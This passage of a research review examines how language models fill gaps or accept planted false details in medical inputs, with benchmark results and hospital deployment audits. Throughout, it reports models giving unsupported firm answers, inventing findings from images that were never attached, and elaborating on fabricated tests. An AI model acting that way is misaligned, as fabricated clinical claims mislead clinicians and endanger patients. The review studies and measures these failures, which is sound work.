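| GPT-5.5 | None | 34.2% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Maximum | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | None | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 12.5% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None | 34.2% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | On | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Reasoning greatly improved accuracy. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.5 chose wrongly in only 2 of 120 pairs, so a strong model can apply the rule. Software that turns reasoning off to save time or money could lose most of this ability.

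When a relevant fact was added, models tended to treat the fuller description as sufficient. This is worrying because a real patient's record may contain dozens of relevant facts and still lack the decisive one. For GPT-5.5 with maximum reasoning, the difference was only four cases and could be due to chance. Irrelevant text instead made models without reasoning less likely to choose the longer case, but reasoning removed most of this effect.

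The test always required a choice between two cases, so it can't measure how often a model would abstain when given only one. A model could identify which of two cases is undecidable and still answer that case when a user asks for a decision.

Vera Zúñiga ran a test closer to practice, in which Claude Opus 5.5 could ask questions and a simulated clinician answered them. Zúñiga created 1,200 emergency cases for six scores and formulas, half of which could not be decided from the note alone. Opus 5.5 put 99.6% of the patients in the right category. It nearly always asked for missing facts, and answered too early in only 0.2% of cases.

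Opus 5.5 did less well in another version of the test, where the simulated clinician could not answer 10% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 5%. It answered too early in 2.7% of all cases, or about 5% of those that were undecidable at the start. The failure rate may be much higher in cases where asking did not help. Other systems in the same test, which never answered early, had to leave roughly a tenth of all cases open. If Opus 5.5's premature answers all came from a similar group of cases, it filled the gap in about a quarter of that group. This is a rough estimate from simulated patients, but it suggests that asking questions mainly lowers g, the share of cases with a gap, and does less to reduce h1.

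*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases in real hospital records. The systems could answer "yes" or "no", or defer by answering "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". When they should have deferred, they gave a firm verdict in 21.3–55.3% of cases. When the record supported a verdict, they deferred in only 7.3–16.5%. These ranges are close to the pooled results of *ClinDet-Bench*, although the cases that called for deferral here include ambiguous ones where no facts were missing. The reference verdicts came from other AI systems, which agreed with clinicians on 91% of the cases in a sample with clear labels.

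In one case, a patient with liver disease had become confused and had fluid in the abdomen. The systems had to judge whether the record established a trigger for the confusion and whether the hospital had checked the likely causes. An infection of the fluid is the most dangerous possible trigger, but nobody had taken a sample. This omission in the patient's care was no reason to rule out infection. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a firm answer, and seven ruled out infection because tests of the blood, urine and chest had found none.

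Raising the reasoning effort from low to high changed accuracy in these cases by only 0.7 percentage points, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in finding the right evidence. In *When to Stop Asking*, each patient's facts fitted into a sentence or two, so the good results of reasoning models there may not carry over to long records.

### How often cases are undecidable

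*ClinDet-Bench* can't be used to estimate g, because the researchers chose how many cases would be undecidable. Vera Zúñiga estimated g from 584 published case reports by having a model extract the facts and a program apply the rule. Only 52% of the reports contained enough information to determine the patient's category, and this share depended heavily on which risk score was used.

| Score | Used for | Reports that settled the category |
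|---|---|---|
| PERC | Ruling out a blood clot in the lung | 90% |
| Cockcroft-Gault | Adjusting drug doses to kidney function | 88% |
| CURB-65 | Severity of pneumonia | 49% |
| Wells | Likelihood of a blood clot in the lung | 19% |
| HEART | Risk in patients with chest pain | 13% |

PERC does well with items missing because one failed criterion is enough to determine the result. HEART uses the patient's history, heart tracing, age, risk factors and a blood test to assign one of three categories, so one missing item often leaves two categories possible.

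Doctors write case reports for other doctors and may leave out routine findings that the hospital had on file. The model that extracted the facts also made mistakes, particularly with HEART. In a smaller sample of 100 reports, 59% had enough information to settle the category. For HEART, the share was 60% of 20 reports, compared with 13% of 125 in the larger sample. These percentages are therefore only a rough guide to g in a hospital.

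In his simulations, 25% of cases were undecidable when each item had a 10% chance of being missing, and 61% were undecidable when the chance was 30%. A record can therefore contain most of the items and still often fail to support a decision.

Of the 584 reports, 48% were undecidable. With the step-by-step prompt in *ClinDet-Bench*, a model gave firm answers to 45% of undecidable cases. If both rates held, a model would make an unsupported decision in about 22% of all cases, while the rate in a test with only complete cases would be about 1%. If a newer model answered only 5% of undecidable cases too early, the 22% would fall to between 2% and 3%. The choice of model and whether it can ask questions therefore matter about as much as how complete the records are.

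Many of those unsupported decisions would turn out to be correct. Vera Zúñiga also tested a system that treated missing items as normal, and it put 91.2% of his simulated patients in the right risk category. It was right in more than four-fifths of even the undecidable cases, because most findings are absent in most patients. But nearly all of its errors underestimated the risk, and it placed 8.5% of all patients in a category that was too low.

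## Medical questions made unanswerable or seeded with false details

*ClinDet-Bench* mixed complete cases with undecidable ones. Other researchers have built tests in which every question lacks the right answer or a decisive fact, asks about an image that was never supplied, or contains a planted false detail. These tests have produced some of the highest hallucination rates reported in medicine, often well above 50%.

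In the earlier formula, g is the share of cases with a gap. It is 0 in a test with only complete inputs and 1 in a test where every case has a gap. Either test can mislead, and which one misleads more depends on how common gaps are in practice. Suppose h0 is 1% and h1 is 50%, close to the step-by-step results for the risk scores.

| Share of cases with a gap | Rate in practice | Complete-input test is too low by a factor of | All-gap test is too high by a factor of |
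|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 2 | 25 |
| 12.4% | 7.1% | 7 | 7 |
| 48% | 24.5% | 25 | 2 |

The two tests are wrong by the same factor when

g = √h0 / (√h0 + √h1)

which is 12.4% here. If gaps are rarer than that, the all-gap test gives the more distorted picture. If they are as common as in Vera Zúñiga's case reports, where 48% lacked a decisive fact, the complete-input test does.

This comparison assumes that the trap creates the kind of gap found in practice. Several of these tests do something else.

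### Exam questions without the right answer

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, took 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the right answer to each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted any other choice as a hallucination. GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 80.8% of cases, more often than the 75% expected from picking at random.

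The models also had to state their confidence in each answer as a number from 0 to 1. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are right. The study used three measures of how far the models fell short of this:

- The calibration gap is the average confidence minus the share of right answers.
- The expected calibration error sorts answers into ten bins by confidence, takes the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. This prevents overconfidence in one bin from cancelling out underconfidence in another.
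- The unsafe confident error rate is the share of all questions that a model got wrong with a confidence of at least 0.8.

The table compares the ordinary questions with the versions that lacked the right answer. In those versions, choosing "insufficient information" counted as right.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary questions | Abstained, answer removed | Average confidence, ordinary → removed | Confident errors, ordinary → removed |
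|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.81 → 0.69 | 3.4% → 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 0.91 → 0.86 | 18.0% → 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 0.90 → 0.87 | 24.8% → 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 0.99 → 1.00 | 49.8% → 76.0% |

Of these four models, GPT-5 gave the most wrong answers but the fewest confident wrong answers. Only 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence of 0.8 or more, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. Software that discarded GPT-5's answers below 0.8 would have caught about three-quarters of its errors. It would probably have discarded many right answers too, because GPT-5's average confidence on ordinary questions was only 0.81.

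The researchers compared the models' stated confidence with their internal probabilities where these were available. Mistral's stated confidence averaged 0.998, but its probability for the chosen option was 0.657. GPT-4o's stated confidence of 0.863 was close to its probability of 0.883, but both were far too high for a model that was wrong in 61.8% of cases.

Some of the published figures can't be right. The table omits a fifth model, LLaMA-3, because the paper reports confident errors in 82.8% of cases but errors of any kind in only 79.8%. Expected calibration error can't be smaller than the size of the calibration gap, yet for GPT-4o-mini the paper reports an error of 0.491 and a gap of 0.503. The counts for GPT-5 don't have this problem. All five models are now old, so these results are mainly useful for judging the method.

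### Was the information insufficient?

Tahermazandarani and colleagues meant removing the correct answer to represent a case in which the evidence doesn't support a definite diagnosis or treatment, but they removed nothing from the question itself. Suppose a question asks which vitamin deficiency causes scurvy, and the options are vitamin A, vitamin D, vitamin K and "insufficient information". The question contains enough information to work out that the answer is vitamin C. All four options are therefore false, and there is no option for saying so.

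This might partly explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. A model that can work out the answer has good reason to reject "insufficient information" and may then pick the closest remaining option. A weaker model that can't may be more likely to abstain. The explanation doesn't fit Mistral, which was the least accurate model on ordinary questions but still abstained less often than GPT-4o. Adding a "none of the above" option would show how much of the 80.8% was due to the wording.

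The test shows that models tend to pick an option from a list even when none is right. That could matter in a hospital, for instance if a model has to choose a billing code from a menu that lacks the correct one. But it is a different failure from inventing an allergy. The exam question left out no patient facts, so the 80.8% can't be used as h1 for gaps in a patient's record.

A second experiment left the right answer in place and added a cautionary note to the question. The mildest note said that some clinical details might be incomplete, and the strongest said that the information might not be enough for a certain diagnosis. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, and its average confidence at about 0.80. Nothing was missing from these questions either, so a model that largely ignored the note was behaving reasonably, though the researchers see this as a failure to respond to uncertainty.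 The notes had some effect on the weaker models; GPT-4o-mini's confident errors, for example, fell from 24.8% to 16.2% with the strongest note.

### Exam questions with a decisive fact removed

A better test removes a fact from the question. *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of medical tests for language models, points out that most of these tests combine precise information with multiple-choice questions. Doctors more often start with incomplete information and an open question. The survey reports that models score significantly lower on the same material when information is incomplete.

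Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built the MedAbstain test from about 2,000 questions. Half came from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, and half from AMBOSS, a private collection. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one most needed to solve it, and rewrote the question without that fact. The researchers still counted the original answer as correct, and they tested each question with and without the fact, and with and without an option to abstain.

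The table shows GPT-4.1's results without examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Version of the question | Accuracy, MedQA | Accuracy, AMBOSS | Average number of plausible options, MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% | 76.4% | 1.94 |
| Option to abstain added | 80.0% | 74.4% | 2.05 |
| Fact removed | 69.1% | 60.1% | 2.65 |
| Fact removed and option to abstain added | 65.1% | 59.6% | 2.87 |

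The last column comes from conformal prediction, a method for measuring a model's uncertainty. The researchers used 30% of the questions to find a cutoff q. For each of the other questions, they then listed every option y for which

1 − p(y) ≤ q

where p(y) is the probability the model gives to that option. They set q so that the list should contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. A longer list means a less certain model.

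GPT-4.1's list grew from 1.94 to 2.65 options when the fact was missing, so its probabilities reflected the loss, yet its reported abstention rate was exactly 0%. Machcha and colleagues conclude that, across models, adding an option to abstain raises uncertainty far more than removing a fact does, but GPT-4.1 shows the opposite pattern on these MedQA questions. For the other models, part of the increase may come from having one more option available to list.

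The 0% abstention rate is also somewhat suspect. The paper reports it for all four OpenAI models in every condition, while most of the open models abstained at least occasionally. In the tables for step-by-step reasoning, several OpenAI results are identical to four decimal places whether or not the fact was missing, which suggests a copying error. The instructions for that condition were also contradictory, because they asked the model to explain its reasoning and then told it that it only needed to output the option.

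The open models varied widely in how often they abstained. On MedQA questions with a fact removed, Llama 3.1 8B abstained in 3.5% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 48.9%. But most of Qwen2.5 7B's abstentions were unrelated to the missing fact, since it also abstained on 38.2% of the complete questions. Its accuracy on the complete questions fell from 54.3% to 38.1% when it was allowed to abstain.

### When an answer to an incomplete question is a hallucination

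GPT-4.1 still picked the original answer to 69.1% of the MedQA questions after the fact was removed. MedQA is public, so GPT-4.1 may have been trained on some of the questions. In other cases, the remaining facts may have been enough to answer the question, so there was no gap. An error count over all the altered questions therefore doesn't measure h1.

A small human check gives a better estimate. Annotators judged that an expert would abstain or ask for more information on 38 of 49 altered questions. Qwen models answered 33 of those 38 and abstained on the other 5. They also abstained on 2 of the 11 questions that an expert could have answered.

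If every answer given without enough information counts as a hallucination, h1 was 33 out of 38, or 87%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 94%. Some of those answers will have matched the original answer, so the rate would be lower if only false answers counted. The same choice of definition arises with an unsupported "no known drug allergies".

The 87% is well above the 36–56% from the risk scores, and the instructions probably explain part of the difference. Machcha and colleagues told the models that exactly one option was correct and asked them to make their best effort to select it, which makes guessing a reasonable response. *ClinDet-Bench* found that asking models to be cautious cut premature answers considerably, so an instruction that encourages guessing could plausibly increase them. The 87% also comes from small open models and very few questions.

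Removing the most informative fact is also a harsh choice, since real records lose facts for many reasons, but this mostly affects g. Once a required fact is missing, it matters little whether a researcher or a receptionist left it out, unless the absence is itself informative.

### Images that were never supplied

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested a much larger gap than a missing fact by asking models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The questions covered 20 categories in medicine and other fields. A typical one asked what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 judged the responses and counted each one as a "mirage" unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

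The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a complete chest X-ray report that found no acute abnormality. Gemini 3 Pro described a large stroke on a brain scan. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, and both gave convincing anatomical detail.

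Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence made the problem worse, and most then produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The models detected the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than when software called them directly, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question removed most of this advantage. This matters for hospital software, which may record a scan as attached even if the upload failed.

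The invented findings also tended to be diseases. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, claiming that an image was attached when none was. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, were more common in total. A model that invents an image may therefore overestimate risk, unlike one that treats missing items in a risk score as normal, which tends to underestimate it.

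Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation for both the mirages and their content. During training, a model always receives an image that matches the question, so nothing teaches it what to do without one. If it ignores the image altogether, the increase in its training loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is

loss without the image − loss with the image = I(A; V | Q)

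The right-hand side is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the model has the question Q. If the question already determines the answer, this information is close to zero and the model loses almost nothing by ignoring the image. At test time, it answers as if it had the image that most often accompanies such a question. Images tend to be included in training data because they show something noteworthy, so the assumed image often shows disease.

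The earlier argument about base rates needs refining for the same reason, because a model that fills a gap draws on what its training documents usually contain, which may differ from what most patients have. The two probably agree for allergies, since notes often say "no known drug allergies", but published skin photographs don't reflect what most patients have.

Correct answers about medical images can hide this failure. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical model that received only the text got 55.3% right, more than two of the systems that also received the X-ray. Four other systems used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the researchers swapped in an X-ray that called for the opposite answer. A test with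 complete inputs can therefore credit a model with reading an X-ray when it relied on the question, and the answer may look the same if the X-ray later fails to load.

Training can greatly reduce the problem. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to answer each training question when it came with the correct image, and to decline when it came with a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of another kind. Across 15 training runs on 10 open models, the share of blank or wrong images that led to a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages from blank images disappeared, and most of the remaining ones involved a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

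But the trained models also declined some questions that had the correct image. Across four runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25%.

The mirage rates are a fair estimate of h1 in one situation, when software loses an image without telling the model. In that situation, g is probably small. If one upload in 1,000 failed and the model invented findings in 60% of those cases, the overall hallucination rate would rise by only 0.06 percentage points. The harm could still be serious, because diagnosing melanoma from a photograph that never arrived is worse than most errors in a note.

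### Invented details planted in a case

Another kind of test adds false details to the input. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. Physicians checked the cases. A response counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the made-up detail, for instance by explaining what the nonexistent test result meant.

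Six models produced 5,400 responses under three conditions: default settings, a cautionary prompt, and a temperature of 0. (The 300 probably include both the short and long versions of each case, since 300 × 6 × 3 is already 5,400.) The paper reports hallucination rates of 50% to 82% across models and prompting methods, but that range can't cover every result with the cautionary prompt, which cut the average from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. A temperature of 0 made no significant difference, so random variation in the output was not the main cause of the hallucinations.

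According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the caution was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The notes of caution in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' exam questions had much less effect, but they were misleading because the questions were complete. The Mount Sinai warning was accurate because the prompts did contain false details.

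All six models are now old, but a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5. GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. It responded much better than GPT-4o to a single cautionary prompt, which reduced its rate to 7.67%. GPT-5 avoided building on nearly all the made-up terms when warned, so an inability to recognise them can't explain the 65%.

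This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the prompt also makes the model treat rare but real tests and conditions as possible errors. Running the same prompt on cases without false details would measure how often this happens.

### Why a false detail differs from a missing one

A model that repeats a false detail is faithful to its input but relies on it too much, while a model that fills a gap adds information the input doesn't contain. The remedies for these errors can conflict. An instruction to use only what the record contains should make a model less likely to invent an allergy, but it does not prompt the model to flag a false allergy that the record lists.

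False details therefore need their own term in the formula. Let f be the share of cases with a false detail, and hf the rate at which the model accepts or builds on it. If no case has both a gap and a false detail, then

rate in practice = (1 − g − f)·h0 + g·h1 + f·hf

Omar and colleagues measured hf for one unusual kind of false detail. Real records contain many errors, but they rarely mention diseases that don't exist. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classifies their 2025 study as not mimicking real-world use because of "Intentional Misrepresentation".

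The lack of realism could bias the result in either direction. Made-up terms almost never appear in practice, so f is close to zero for them and we can infer little about ordinary use from the 50–82% range. But a made-up disease is easier to catch than a typical error in a record. A model can notice that a disease name is unfamiliar, but it can't tell from "allergic to penicillin" alone that somebody entered it for the wrong patient. For ordinary errors, hf could therefore be higher than in these tests, and a general warning might help less.

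A later study from Mount Sinai came closer to practice. Researchers inserted one fabricated recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries, according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). One told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the study tested nine models with more than a million prompts, and that the models could repeat false claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes. A model could in principle use general medical knowledge to recognise the milk advice as wrong. An incorrect allergy in the same summary would be a harder test because allergies are specific to the patient.

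### Which rates could stand for h1

A rate can be used as h1 only if it comes from cases that lack a fact the task requires and measures how often the model supplies that fact anyway.

| Test | Problem with the input | Rate | Could it stand for h1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer removed | No correct option, but no missing patient fact | 80.8% (GPT-5) | No |
| Decisive fact removed | Missing fact that an expert would need | 87% of 38 cases (Qwen models) | Roughly, for old models under pressure to answer |
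| Image never supplied | Missing image | Over 60% on average | Yes, for images lost without warning |
| False detail planted | One made-up detail | 65% (GPT-5), 7.67% with a caution | No, it measures hf |

Even the two usable rates probably overstate h1 for current models. Claude Opus 5.5 answered too early in only about 5% of the risk-score cases that were initially undecidable, although the test let it ask questions first. Nobody appears to have published MedAbstain or missing-image results for the strongest models of late 2026.

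Neither rate applies directly to letters and consultation notes. A multiple-choice question forces a model to pick something, and a question about an X-ray is entirely about the missing image, but a model writing a letter without the patient's allergy information can leave allergies out. That would lower h1, though the habit of including an allergy line could raise it. The missing-image test does show that models invent findings even when they have no list of options to choose from. The closest equivalent to MedAbstain for letters and notes would be to delete one required fact from a complete case and count how often the finished document contains an invented replacement.

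## Hospital assistants reading real, incomplete records

In the tests on risk scores and exam questions, researchers chose which facts to leave out. Real hospital records have gaps because letters get lost, appointments are rushed and patients are treated elsewhere. Some hospitals now run assistants that answer questions from these records, and Stanford and Duke have published error counts for theirs. Interpreting those counts requires some idea of how often a record lacks a fact that a doctor needs.

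### How often information is missing

*Missing clinical information during primary care visits* (Smith et al., 2005) surveyed 253 clinicians at 32 primary care clinics in Colorado. According to American Medical News (2005), the clinicians reported missing information in 13.6% of 1,614 visits, and in 44% of the visits with missing information they thought this could harm the patient. According to UCSF's *Short Takes* (2005), laboratory results were missing in 6.1% of all visits, radiology results in 3.8% and medication information in 3.2%.

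These figures are more than twenty years old, and Smith and colleagues found that information was missing much less often in practices with full electronic records, which are now common. But the survey defined missing information narrowly. According to eWeek, it counted only important information that clinicians knew existed and that nobody found before the visit ended. It would not have counted a penicillin allergy that nobody had ever asked about, or a test result that a nurse found after ten minutes of searching, even though a model that drafted a letter before she found it would have lacked the result.

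Information was also about three times as likely to be missing for patients with five or more medical problems. Their records are long, so doctors have the most reason to ask an assistant to summarise them. An assistant may therefore encounter missing information more often than it would in an average visit.

Suppose 13.6% of cases have a gap and a model hallucinates in 1% of cases without one. Its overall hallucination rate is 7.7% if it fills half of the gaps with invented information, and 1.5% if it fills 5% of them.

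Electronic records make test results easier to find, but they don't include what nobody wrote down. In the study of recorded visits to US veterans' clinics, which found many unverifiable statements in doctors' notes, the notes also omitted most of the issues that patients had raised, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2024). For a single decision, the share of cases with a gap can be much higher than 13.6%. For example, 48% of the published case reports lacked a fact needed to settle a risk category.

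### What a blank entry can mean

A blank allergy section, like a missing test, can have several explanations. The patient may have told a doctor that they have no allergies, nobody may have asked, or a letter from another hospital that mentions a penicillin allergy may never have arrived. Only the first explanation justifies writing "no known drug allergies".

Researchers who extract data from medical notes therefore often use three labels: "yes", "no" and "not documented". In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) tested how consistently models apply them. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano read discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves, and labelled 17 items such as shock or cognitive impairment. A "no" required an explicit negative statement in the summary. Murin gave each model three prompts that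 asked for the same labels in different words, then compared the answers.

Across 6,500 summaries, the smaller model's answers to the three prompts disagreed 24,523 times.

| Labels that disagreed | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

Changing the wording rarely turned a "yes" into a "no". Far more often, it turned "not documented" into "no" or the reverse. If the summary never mentions an item, answering "no" fills a small gap in the record. But Murin had no human labels to show which answer was right, so the study measures how unstable the distinction is, not how often the models filled gaps. Some summaries are also ambiguous. For example, a normal neurological examination may or may not justify a "no" for cognitive impairment.

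The larger model, GPT-5.4, was no more consistent than the small one at distinguishing absent findings ("no") from unmentioned ones ("not documented"). Murin measured agreement between prompts with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On 1,500 summaries, the median kappa was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for GPT-5.4. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", the medians rose to 0.81 and 0.91, so GPT-5.4 was more consistent about whether a finding was present. Both models ran without reasoning. Reasoning had helped a great deal with incomplete risk scores, so a reasoning model might do better here too.

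Merging the two labels makes the data look more reliable, but it removes the distinction that matters to a doctor about to prescribe penicillin.

### How ChatEHR loads a patient's record

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, an assistant that Stanford Medicine built into its electronic health record. Stanford released it to about 7,000 physicians and other clinicians in September 2025, and they used it in 23,000 sessions over the first three months. Users of Stanford's previous tool had to copy text from the record and paste it into a separate program.

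A ChatEHR session works as follows:

1. The user opens a tab in the patient's record and selects the types of data and the period to include.
2. ChatEHR collects the selected data, which can include notes, drug orders, laboratory results, reports and records from other healthcare providers.
3. It selects a model that can handle that amount of text. If the record is too long, it splits the text into parts, has the model process them in parallel and combines the results.
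4. The user asks a question and can follow up with more.

The longest records contain 20 million tokens (words or parts of words), so the third step is necessary for some patients.

The first step can leave out information that is in the full record. A user who selects only the past year will exclude an allergic reaction from five years ago. Slightly under half of the sessions used no records from other providers, so the model could not see treatment that only those providers had recorded. Users also asked for scanned documents, which weren't yet available to the model.

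Stanford's team anticipated the problem and gave ChatEHR's model standing instructions not to "fill in gaps with assumptions nor general medical knowledge". If the model can't find an answer, it should explain that the information is either absent from the data or possibly outside the selected period. This is better than a plain "no" because the user learns where to look next.

We don't know how well the instruction works, because the paper doesn't compare answers with and without it. The team chose the instruction from three candidates after a physician had scored 150 answers about ten patients. Complete and accurate answers earned a full point and incomplete ones half a point, so the scoring didn't specifically reward a model for admitting that a fact was missing.

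### How Stanford counted unsupported claims

Shah and colleagues sampled 10% of the conversations from September 9 to December 1, 2025. The sample contained 719 summaries, which they checked with software:

- The software cut each summary and the patient's record into overlapping pieces of 500 characters.
- For each piece of the summary, it retrieved up to 200 pieces of the record with the most similar meaning.
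- Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the retrieved text supported every clinically relevant fact in that piece of the summary.
- The software then sorted the unsupported facts into hallucinations, which corresponded to nothing in the record, and inaccuracies, which contradicted the record or misrepresented how certain something was.

The summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Both count as hallucinations under the broader definition used here, for a total of 2.33 per summary. An earlier check of 447 summaries from a pilot in July 2025 found 2.49, so the rate hardly changed when ChatEHR went into wider use.

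Half of the 719 summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. If the claims had been spread randomly, the share would have been

e^(−2.33) · (1 + 2.33) = 32%

The errors were therefore clustered, and the other half of the summaries must have averaged between 3.7 and 4.7 errors each. Some records or requests were evidently much harder than others. Breaking the results down by record length and completeness would help explain why, but the paper doesn't do this.

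ChatEHR's rate is more than five times the 0.42 hallucinations per note that GPT-4 produced when writing consultation notes from full transcripts. The two studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to incomplete records. A summary of several years of treatment may contain more claims than a note about one consultation. Stanford's judge was also a model, with strict instructions to count a fact as unsupported if a reader could infer it only from outside knowledge. In the study of three AI scribes, changing the reviewer's instructions changed the rate several-fold.

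The judge could also flag a true claim because it missed the evidence. The 200 retrieved pieces contain at most 100,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens, while about 65% of ChatEHR's queries involved more than 120,000 tokens. For a record of that size, the judge received at most about a fifth of the text for each piece of the summary it checked. Retrieval should find the most relevant fifth, but it can fail when the record describes the same fact in different words from the summary.

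Some errors may also have gone uncounted. The judge gave each piece of a summary one verdict and a one- or two-sentence explanation, so a piece with three errors might have added only one or two to the total.

### Flagged claims that the record supports

Duke tested its assistant, Scout, with a similar method. Scout searches the record in several steps and links each claim to the entry it came from. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge Scout's answers to 70 tasks, each about a different patient, and then checked some of GPT-4.1's decisions by hand. They took the judge's prompts from earlier work, apparently Stanford's, since the two definitions of moderate harm are almost identical.

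The judge found 27 hallucinations (0.38 per output by the paper's figures) and 24 inaccuracies (0.34 per output). About two-thirds of the outputs had neither.

Gao and colleagues then compared every claim in five of the outputs with the patients' charts. The judge had accepted 170 of the 187 claims, all correctly. It had flagged the other 17, but the charts supported 11 of those. The judge had missed evidence that Scout cited for some of the 11 and had marked correct summaries as mistakes for others. Two more flagged claims were true but lacked a proper citation. The remaining four, about 2% of all the claims, were wrong. The errors that Gao and colleagues describe were outdated findings that newer notes contradicted and symptoms in the wrong list.

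If 11 in 17 of Stanford's flags were mistaken, as Duke's were, ChatEHR's rate would fall from 2.33 to 0.82 per summary. The 95% confidence interval for Duke's share of mistaken flags runs from roughly 41% to 83%, which would put ChatEHR's rate between 0.4 and 1.4. The lower figure would match the rate for GPT-4's consultation notes. This correction is rough, because Duke's sample was tiny and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be a better judge than GPT-4.1. But it shows that the apparent fivefold difference between full transcripts and real records could be mostly due to the judge.

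A larger audit found a similar problem with general facts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 statements that a model had flagged in answers about heart guidelines. The model was wrong to flag 235 of them (39%), and 284 (47%) were true hallucinations. Most of the true hallucinations were close to correct, with errors such as a slightly wrong threshold or an overly strong recommendation. Guidelines are much tidier than patient records, so a model that checks claims against a record may well make more mistakes.

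Doctors can also mistake a real finding for one that the assistant made up. *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes how a general practitioner in Shenzhen, China, who is one of the paper's two authors, used an assistant in his hospital's office software. In one case, the possible diagnoses were an inflammation of the spinal cord and an autoimmune disorder that causes blood clots. After the doctor uploaded more of the patient's records, the assistant supported its answer with a specific MRI finding. He didn't remember it from the radiology reports and assumed that the assistant had made it up, but he later found similar wording in a neurologist's note.

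The study covers one doctor and three selected cases, and it doesn't estimate how often this happens. But it illustrates why hallucinations are harder to count in a real record than in a one-page case description. Someone has to search every document to confirm that a claim has no source.

The assistant's answer had a flaw too, because it didn't indicate whether it had used the neurologist's note about the scan or the radiologist's report. The note may deserve less weight. Sun and Sun also warn of the opposite mistake, in which a doctor takes a model's guess for a fact from the record. That mistake is the more dangerous of the two when a model fills a gap in the record.

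Studies with human reviewers have reported very different rates too. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. In a more recent Stanford pilot of AI-written hospital summaries, physicians reported hallucinations in 2 of 100, according to TechTarget.

| Output | Who judged it | Hallucinations | Inaccuracies |
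|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR, 719 summaries (Shah and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 per summary | 1.60 per summary |
| Scout, 70 tasks (Gao and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 | 0.38 per output | 0.34 per output |
| GPT-4, 100 emergency visits | Research team | 42% of summaries | 10% of summaries |
| Stanford pilot, 100 hospital summaries (TechTarget) | Physicians using the tool | 2% of summaries | 20% of summaries |

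GPT-4's age probably explains part of the difference between the last two rows. Physicians trying to discharge a patient may also search less thoroughly for errors than a research team. And the studies may have distinguished hallucinations from inaccuracies differently, since hallucinations were more common than inaccuracies in one study and less common in the other.

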